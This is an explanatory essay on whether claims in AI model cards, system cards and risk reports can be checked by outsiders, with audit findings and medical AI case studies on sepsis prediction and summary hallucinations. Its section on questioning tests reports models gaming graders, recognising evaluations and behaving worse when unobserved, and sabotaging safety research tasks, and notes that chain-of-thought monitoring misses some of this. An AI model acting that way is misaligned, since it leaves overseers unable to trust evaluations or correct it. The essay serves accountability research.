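# Model cards and system cards as claims that outsiders can challenge

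## What model cards and system cards are, and what makes a claim in them open to challenge

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a machine-learning model. It covers what the model is for, how it scored in tests and where it fails. A system card is a longer document that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). It also covers the safeguards around the model and the developer's own safety tests. A risk report, the newest of the three, presents the developer's argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Customers, regulators and researchers rely on these documents because few of them can examine the models. An outsider can prove a statement in one of these documents wrong only if the statement is precise enough to make clear what would contradict it.

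### From model cards to risk reports

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to every model they release. The paper was presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. It pointed out that makers of electronic components supply datasheets showing how a part performs under different test conditions, while machine learning had no such custom. People found errors in models only after they had started using them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

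Mitchell and colleagues' template has nine parts, from basic details and intended use to caveats. Several of its prompts cover details a sceptic would want: the model version, the decision threshold and the reason for it, the uncertainty in each figure, the evaluation data, and an address for comments. In a sample card for a smile detector, they gave error rates by age and gender at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals, on a public set of celebrity photographs. Anyone with the model could recompute these rates. But they wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and recommended outside audits and adversarial testing alongside it.

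In February 2022 Meta released a pilot "system card" for the ranking of the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that a card for one model gives a poor picture of a product in which many models work together. The original model card guidance also suits large language models poorly. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that it predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) was inspired by both earlier formats and covered usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. Since then, "system card" has mostly meant a long safety document that accompanies a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, covers biological weapons, hacking, child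 safety, election integrity and covert influence campaigns.

Risk reports began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described as practice for possible future obligations. They put the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was its first under its revised safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It differs from a system card in scope because Anthropic assesses all its models together, including those it runs only internally, considers its security and safeguards along with the models' abilities, and gives an overall verdict for each category of risk.

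Developers write all of these documents and largely control them, since they pick the tests, word the results and decide what to redact. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, described the cards as voluntary and very uneven. Meta broke down the training data by source in its LLaMA card (67% from one web collection, 4.5% from GitHub), but its Llama 2 card mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA complained that such differences make it hard for readers to tell whether a developer is obscuring information or doesn't have it. A year later, in *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) still found no common structure: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta issued system cards, Microsoft issued "Transparency Notes" and Google favoured model cards. A developer's control can also extend to outside comment. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates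 AI models, reviewed part of a later Anthropic risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

### Four kinds of statement

Model cards and system cards mix measured results, stated limitations, judgements of risk and commitments, often on the same page. What would prove a statement wrong depends on which of these types it is.

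An outsider can refute a measured result by repeating the test and getting a result too different for chance to explain, or by finding a mistake in the data or the grading. In the GPT-4 card, for example, OpenAI reported that the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding "open-domain hallucinations", meaning false information about the world given with confidence. OpenAI used an internal evaluation, so a challenger would first need the test set. Someone might also object that a benchmark fails to measure what its name suggests, but that objection can be sound without refuting the number.

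A stated limitation can be wrong because the model can do something the card says it cannot, or because it fails more widely than the card admits. One good demonstration is enough to prove the first kind of error. The second is harder to prove because developers seldom claim that their list of failures is complete. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-4 card was not comprehensive, so an unlisted failure does not contradict it. The organisers of a 2024 contest at the hacker conference DEF CON avoided this problem by defining a flaw as behaviour outside the model's documented intent and scope. Wording can also make a claim harder to disprove. Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 5.5, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." Readers may take this to mean that the model cannot do so, but it literally describes only what Anthropic had seen, so a hacker who later got such a capability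 out of the model would not disprove it.

Judgements of risk are harder to test against outcomes. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". Its summary gives no probability, and even a probability would be hard to check, since nobody can rerun the year many times and count the catastrophes. A year without a catastrophe would be likely whether the risk was very low or merely low. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the rating, but it would come too late to be useful, and the developer could still blame bad luck. Outsiders therefore have to challenge the argument for the rating: its premises, the evidence for them, and the step from premises to verdict.

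In its February report, for example, Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research and development "very low", arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, scoring so near the top that Anthropic could learn little from them. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A critic can ask whether a survey of 16 colleagues is reliable, whether their answers show that the model could not easily do the job, and whether that would make the risk very low even if it were true. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk is high.

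A developer can revise a risk rating without any catastrophe having occurred. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which set out that change, rests its argument on eight numbered claims, which at least gives critics specific statements to dispute. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though the report's first listed limitation is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. But only the developer can check some of the premises. Anthropic's February report listed real-time filters among its protections against biological misuse. Readers of that report could not have found out what Anthropic disclosed in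 August, that the filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Outsiders can challenge a commitment only by showing that the company broke it, because a commitment is neither true nor false when a company makes it. For that, the text needs a date or a trigger that other people can observe. Anthropic wrote in February that it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, and the next one appeared on 14 August. Outsiders can check that timing, although "expect" is weaker than "will". Anthropic's promise of independent review is much harder to check, because the company itself decides whether one of the conditions for review is met. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under version 3.0 of the policy, a third party must review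 a report if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic deems the report "significantly redacted".

### The parts of a falsifiable claim

An observation can contradict a claim about a model's behaviour only if the claim specifies seven things: the model version, the settings and harness (the software that gives the model its tools and memory during a test), the population of inputs, the metric, a threshold, the uncertainty, and the evidence. If any of these is missing, the developer and a challenger can argue indefinitely without addressing the same claim.

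The version matters because one card can cover more than one. OpenAI's GPT-4 card describes both an early version and the launch version, and a harmful answer from the early one proves little about the other. Settings matter too, because Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so a challenger who uses the ordinary product is not repeating the same test. Dhar and colleagues found that developers often leave out the metric behind a score or how they prompted the model. Their sample card for OLMo 2, a small open model, gives both briefly. It reports a score of 85.1 by exact match on GSM-8K, a set of mathematics word problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

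Developers are most reluctant to hand over the evidence for their claims. After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic said that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" in a letter to the company while the logs stayed private. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for describing how they tested it, but 0.35 for the access and resources the evaluators had and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Auditors who have gone through published claims one by one report that outsiders can check few of them.

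### An invented example

Suppose a developer writes in a model card that its assistant "rarely violates our content policy". Nobody can refute this claim, because the developer gives no number for "rarely" and doesn't specify which questions people were asking. The developer could make the claim falsifiable by writing that "at most 1% of answers to prompts drawn at random from set S violate the policy" and specifying the remaining details.

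| Part | In the invented claim |
|---|---|
| Model version | Assistant 2.1, as released on 3 March |
| Settings and harness | Default settings, safety filters on, no tools or memory |
| Population of inputs | Set S: 50,000 prompts, each equally likely to come up |
| Metric | Share of answers, one per prompt, that two trained graders both mark as violations |
| Threshold | At most 1% |
| Uncertainty | 200 fresh random draws; six or more violations count against the claim |
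| Evidence | The developer's own draws, answers and gradings, open to challengers |

If the true rate is exactly 1%, a challenger who draws 200 prompts should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 violations, and three or four would not be unusual. The probability of six or more is about 1.6%, which is 1 minus the sum of C(200, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(200−k) for k from 0 to 5, where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 200. The probability is lower if the true rate is below 1%. So six violations would be good evidence, but not proof, that the claim is false.

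The test is less reliable at catching a false claim. If the true rate were 3%, three times what the developer promised, a challenger would find at least six violations in 200 draws only about 56% of the time. At 5%, the figure is about 94%. Finding no violations doesn't prove the developer right either, since that would happen about 13% of the time at a true rate of 1%.

Suppose instead that a critic skips the random draw, searches S for violations and publishes six prompts that produce them. The count is the same, but it doesn't refute the claim. One per cent of 50,000 is 500, so the developer has already conceded that there may be hundreds of such prompts, and a determined person ought to find six. Nor can anyone calculate a rate from the six without knowing how many harmless answers the critic passed over. Even one such prompt would refute the claim "the assistant never violates the policy",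 and all six may be well worth fixing. If they came from outside S, they have no bearing on the stated rate, although they might suggest that S poorly represents what users ask. The same caution applies to examples a developer picks. OpenAI warned that those in the GPT-4 card were "cherry picked" and could not show the breadth of a problem.

### Reasons for and against inviting challenges

The simplest reason to invite challenges is that outsiders find errors. Users of an early toxicity classifier noticed that it handled comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" badly, and Mitchell and colleagues' figures for that version showed the same problem. Another reason is that developers have an interest in looking good. Staufer and colleagues cite evidence from AI and other industries that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to game audits and shape the reporting, and they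 want evaluation reports to include ways to request corrections. Claims specific enough to challenge are also useful when nobody challenges them, because a customer can use "at most 1% on set S" to make a decision but can do very little with "rarely".

However, a developer that suffers for every precise claim it gets wrong may make fewer of them and go back to phrases like "rarely" or "we see no indication". Requiring disclosure may not solve this, since companies can respond with what Dhar and colleagues call "compliance washing", publishing something incomplete or selectively positive just to meet the requirement. Dhar and colleagues also note that full model cards already take a lot of work at a time when developers release models quickly.

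Developers also have reasons to keep some details secret. Meta warned in 2022 that too much detail in a system card could help attackers reverse-engineer a system. Anthropic (2025) blacked out parts of its pilot risk report because the text would have increased the risk of misuse or revealed commercially sensitive information. Once a test set is public, a developer can train on it, deliberately or not, which makes the score much less informative. Restricted access partly solves these problems. Anthropic showed METR the redacted passages and asked whether the redactions were appropriate, but the public then has to trust METR instead of checking for itself.

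Weak challenges may also accumulate. A developer that promises to answer every complaint will receive many sets of six hand-picked prompts, and each takes time to investigate. Random sampling does not remove the problem. If a hundred people ran the 200-draw test on a claim whose true rate was exactly 1%, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one of them would get six or more violations, and that person would be the most likely to publish. Defenders of open challenges can reply that a precise claim makes it easier to sort weak challenges from serious ones, because the developer can ask each challenger for the draw, the settings and the gradings, and can repeat the test on fresh prompts when a result looks serious. Somebody still has to do that work, and if the developer does it, the developer is judging complaints against itself.

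## Audits of how many published claims an outsider can check

An outsider can check some claims using only the published document. For example, in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rated alignment risk "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body, and corrected the summary about two weeks later. To check other claims, such as OLMo 2's score on mathematics word problems, an outsider has to rerun the test, which takes access to the same model, questions and settings. Only an insider can check a third kind of claim, such as whether a developer kept its safety filters running all year.

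In 2026, several groups of researchers tried to count how many published claims outsiders can check. They all found that the share was low, although they didn't all count the same thing.

### Two audits that rated claims one by one

In *From Claims to Compliance*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Mahule analysed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. They were rated on a three-point scale aligned with the policy of the OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes principles for AI. Of all the claims, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated and the rest fell in between. Safety claims did worse, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

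Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims. Treating the 412 claims as independent gives almost exactly the same interval, since 1.96 × √(0.381 × 0.619 / 412) is about 4.7 percentage points either way. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and a developer that documents one result carefully probably does the same for the next, so the real uncertainty is likely to be larger.

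In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether someone could validate a claim using only the information released alongside it. Chaudhury applied a six-field reproducibility rubric to 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The most common reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test protocol, and no access to the context of the evaluation. A developer could fix the first two by editing the document. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the sample is small. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share of verifiable claims could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%.

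The two headline figures measure different things. If a developer reports a score, describes the method and cites a technical report but keeps the test questions private, a rater might reasonably call the claim well supported, even though nobody could verify it from the published material. The documents also differ. HELM's reports come from an outside evaluator and many cards on Hugging Face come from small developers, so Mahule's 38.1% is not a figure for the frontier companies. Neither audit estimates how many claims are false.

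Both results also depend on the raters' judgement, and neither abstract names the raters or reports how often they agreed. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much work agreement takes. Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and one in machine learning, picked the claims out of OpenAI's GPT-5 card. They then met with a third expert to settle the list, which took about ten hours over three weeks. The group had to agree on a definition of "deception" before deciding which claims were about it. Meetings like these produce an agreed list but don't measure how far the annotators would have differed on their own.

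Khuu and colleagues identified 74 claims, which they traced to 22 requirements that OpenAI had left implicit. Of these claims, 29 concerned chemical and biological capabilities and only one concerned whether GPT-5 is fair. An audit that counts every claim equally would therefore mostly reflect the topics a developer wrote about most. Khuu and colleagues also found wording that nobody could test. For example, OpenAI wrote that it intended to do more research on users' emotional dependency on the model, but an intention is not a measurable property of GPT-5.

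### What outsiders lack when they try to rerun a test

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, used software to run a much larger audit. They collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The software checked whether each result's record included the temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words) and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, it also checked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these details.

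For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the developers supplied none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of them on average.

Some of the 96.5% of results counted as incomplete may still be reproducible. Someone who reruns a test on default settings may get close without knowing the temperature. The software would also count a setting as missing if the developer had published it somewhere the software didn't search. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee that a result can be reproduced, because Reuel and colleagues didn't require details such as the random seed or the hardware.

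Few people seem to try to check published claims. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold ignores, but they are a good reason not to rely on a single party's number. Reporting by the developer alone was rarer for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for tests of agents (15.1%), yet Mahule found that safety claims are the least verifiable. The two findings probably differ because many safety claims in a card are not benchmark scores, so no outside leaderboard covers them.

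Even complete settings don't help an outsider who can't access the model. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms: Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, and Fable 5, for everyone else, with filters that blocked requests in areas such as biology and hacking. Its system card gave results for one form or the other, depending on the test, and labeled which. Anthropic let a few outside bodies test Mythos 5, but other testers could use only Fable 5. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes how they handled the filters, which either refused a prompt or passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused. The score was 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, and an outsider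 couldn't use either score to refute a claim about Mythos 5.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. The foundation did not want to expose its private test questions.

### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

In its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared the same card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. It reported that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or proprietary evaluation methods, some on very large computing budgets, and some on configurations that the public interface doesn't offer.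 An outsider with enough money could pay for the computing, but only Anthropic can release its internal frameworks. For a time, outsiders could not rerun any of the benchmarks because Anthropic shut both models down worldwide to comply with an emergency US export-control directive.

One of Anthropic's own corrections shows how an internal framework can prevent outsiders from reproducing a result. Anthropic used an internal implementation of BenchCAD, one of the card's multimodal tests. It at first described a change to the grading that it had not yet made when it produced the published scores, so an outsider who followed the description exactly would have graded the answers differently.

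Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either company about contamination (test material leaking into the training data) and about how its models compare with competitors' models. But it found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. Anthropic's comparisons are also weakened by the fact that it generally took competitors' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards, and those tests may have used different settings.

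Simula's harshest criticism was about presentation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result in the card, but Simula argues that it and other regressions are easy to miss beneath a reassuring headline. (Simula saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.) The executive summary partly supports this criticism. It mentions "some regressions" in how the model responds to discussions of suicide and self-harm, but omits the sevenfold increase and calls the model's behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. A sevenfold increase may be small in absolute terms if the starting rate was tiny, and Simula's summary doesn't give the rates. Readers can still check the complaint about emphasis against the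 card itself.

### Questioning a test without rerunning it

A reader can also use a card's own figures to ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what the developer takes it to measure. For the Claude Opus 4.8 card, for example, Anthropic monitored the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in this text about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in a sample of episodes, it found signs in about 0.5% of them that the model was exploiting its awareness of a grader. The gap suggests that monitoring the text misses some of this behaviour. The undercount may not be fivefold, because the higher figure varied with Anthropic's prompt and included cases that Anthropic considered benign.

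Opus 4.8 could also often recognise a test. When the UK AI Security Institute asked it to tell evaluations from real use, it was right 79% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, unprompted deception and cooperation with misuse increased moderately. The model may therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. However, suppressing one meaningless internal pattern reduced the model's talk of being tested about as much as suppressing those representations did, so it is unclear what the intervention changed.

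Another doubt arises because Anthropic used its previous model, Opus 4.7, to summarise its successor's training transcripts and to score how well the successor followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out the values the model should have. Models from the same training pipeline may miss the same problems, so their agreement may be weak evidence. Anthropic did check whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, but that check would not detect mistakes that both models make. Tests by the UK institute and the company Andon Labs only partly reduce this concern, because Anthropic's own models still did most of the judging.

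None of this shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Most of these figures come from training transcripts and the model's internals, so outsiders could not have measured them. Critics can raise these objections only because Anthropic published results that weaken its own conclusions, and a developer that withheld such results would be harder to criticise.

### When developers have good reason to withhold evidence

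Developers can reply that publishing some of the missing evidence would help attackers, and sometimes they are right, as with a full set of prompts for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They conclude that publishing more is not enough on its own, and propose giving outside auditors deep, secure access.

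But this reply doesn't excuse most of the omissions the audits found. Disclosing the temperature setting used on a mathematics benchmark, or wording a claim more clearly, doesn't make anyone more dangerous. *Don't Trust the Process* also argues that limited access, which companies commonly justify by citing trade secrets, privacy and security, makes it easier for them to misrepresent how well their systems perform.

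When publishing evidence would be dangerous, a developer can still show it privately. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would publish their evidence by default. If publication would create a material risk, they would show the evidence to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary with reasons for the redactions. If that were also impossible, they would have to narrow the claim. They could still mention the result as context, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

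Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that few people are qualified to do confidential reviews and that some of them have ties to the companies. They would allow only unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes to review, and would exclude anyone who had worked with a paper's authors in the past five years. Their pilot would handle at most five papers a year, far too few to cover every system card. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports already work in a similar way.

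The demand to narrow a claim is the most useful part of the proposal for system cards, because a developer can meet it without revealing anything. It could write "our tests, which no outsider has reviewed, found no sign of this ability" instead of "the model is below the threshold". The drawback is that an honest developer may have to assert less than it knows. The demand also makes more sense for reassuring claims than for alarming ones. A company has little reason to invent a danger in its own product, so readers can give a report of one some weight even when the evidence stays secret.

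## Two medical AI products whose published accuracy figures were disputed

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic Systems' sepsis-prediction model on their own hospital's patients and found it much less accurate than Epic had reported. Epic's figures came from an information sheet for customers, which served much the same purpose as a model card. In 2024, the Texas attorney general accused Pieces Technologies of advertising an error rate on its website that was probably wrong. The two sides settled without establishing the real rate.

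### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and one in three patients who die in a hospital has it. Early treatment helps, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis as it develops. In 2018 Epic, which makes the electronic records software that more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that updated each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic built the model from the records of about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it.

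Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Outsiders had little information beyond Epic's own figures. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, complained in Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021) that the developer alone decided what went into the confidential sheet.

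*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), so chance does not explain the difference from Epic's figures.

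A hospital has to choose the score at which the model triggers an alert. Michigan Medicine used a score of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was only 33%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they checked at every alert for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

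Doctors still gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late, the group an early warning would help most.

### Why the figures differed

Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of the federal health agencies and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

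The Michigan result undermined the conclusion a hospital would naturally draw from Epic's number, that the model could warn staff about sepsis they had not yet noticed. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent ability to predict sepsis could have come from doctors who already suspected an infection. The result did not strictly refute the number itself, because Epic may well have measured 0.76 to 0.83 on its own patients with its own definition.

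A later study tested this suspicion directly. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when the researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. In that study, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold. The company said, in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that such a threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic is right that the threshold affects the number of alerts, but the choice of threshold doesn't explain the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Raising the threshold would also have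 made the model miss more than two-thirds of the cases.

Epic also said that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. Choosing a new threshold or rescaling the scores could not have closed the gap, because neither changes the order in which the model ranks patients, and the AUC depends only on that order. Retraining the model on a hospital's own records can change the order, but Epic did not make that its standard advice until it overhauled the product.

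The company's best argument was that the model would probably have helped the 183 patients who received antibiotics late. The researchers had cited the same number to show how little the model added. If staff had responded to one alert per patient, they would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183. Some hospitals might accept that workload because early treatment can save a life, but the benefit is much weaker than one would expect from an AUC of 0.83.

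In correspondence with the Pew Charitable Trusts, described in *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic complained that the Michigan team had ignored two published studies of the model. It also cited research at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. That finding is compatible with an AUC of 0.63, because a model with modest accuracy could still save lives if its alerts made staff more attentive.

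Epic also denied that the model was secret. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said that customers' administrators could see the full formula and that accuracy figures were on its customer website. This access helps hospitals with their own data scientists, but not patients or researchers elsewhere.

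### The revised model

In 2022 Epic revised the model. In company documents obtained by STAT for *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. These changes closely match the criticisms from Michigan, although other researchers also reported problems with the first version before the revision or soon after it.

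Three teams published tests of version 2 in 2026. All three used forms of Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that combines signs of suspected infection with signs of failing organs.

| Hospitals | Visits | Trained on local data? | AUC per visit | AUC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four health systems in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) |
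| Mass General Brigham, Massachusetts | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
| Tufts Medicine, Massachusetts | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

The four-system study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), has the same first author as the 2021 paper. This time the outside results broadly agreed with Epic's own AUC range of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. When the researchers counted only warnings that came before a clinician's first sepsis-related order, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, so the new model does more than flag patients whom clinicians already suspect of having sepsis.

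The same study found that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 at one health system to 0.84 at another, which is a reason to be careful with the 2021 result. A test at one hospital can show that a developer's figure doesn't hold there, but not how the model performs everywhere else. A developer's tests at three sites can't show that either.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored the same predictions for the same patients against three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94, depending on the definition. They also quote a range of 0.84 to 0.88 from Epic's validation of version 2, which differs slightly from the range Wong and colleagues give. Wong and colleagues got theirs from a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic staff, while Dutta and colleagues cite a document on Epic's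 customer website. An outsider challenging Epic's claim would first have to find out which range the company stands by.

The newest of the three, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), questions the usual way of calculating the AUC. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, but researchers usually reduce each hospital visit to one score. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. This method ignores false alarms the model raised for sepsis patients before those eight hours. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, which left the model less time to raise a false alarm.

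Tuttle and colleagues then checked, for each hourly prediction, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. They also simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, as many hospitals do. An early false alert could then block a later correct one, and the AUC fell to 0.53.

The other teams' per-prediction results were much better than 0.62, probably in part because they had trained the model on local data. Tuttle and colleagues' hourly averaging may also have lowered their own figure. Even so, Wong and colleagues found that staff would need to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, a workload that a hospital could fail to anticipate even from an accurate AUC.

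Several outside studies found that Epic's original model performed poorly, including *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested it in two county emergency departments in Texas. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan paper, Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used the original, compared with 95 on version 2.

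### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

Pieces, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and the company had recently announced that the software had drafted more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A hallucination in one of these summaries could be a diagnosis the patient never had.

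In its advertising, Pieces put the rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and the rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. Nobody can test these figures without knowing what makes an error critical or severe, who decides, and what the company is counting. If it counts summaries, 5.4 million of them could contain up to 54 severe hallucinations without contradicting the claim. If it counts sentences and a summary has 20 of them, the limit would be 1,080.

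Confirming such a low rate also takes a lot of work. If the rate is per summary, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 random summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that it was below 1 in 100,000, because 0.99999^300,000 is about 0.05. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Refuting the claim could take much less work. Two severe errors in 10,000 random summaries would be strong evidence against it, since a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce at least two only about 0.5% of the time. But the reviewer would need the patients' charts to compare with the summaries, so a hospital would have to cooperate.

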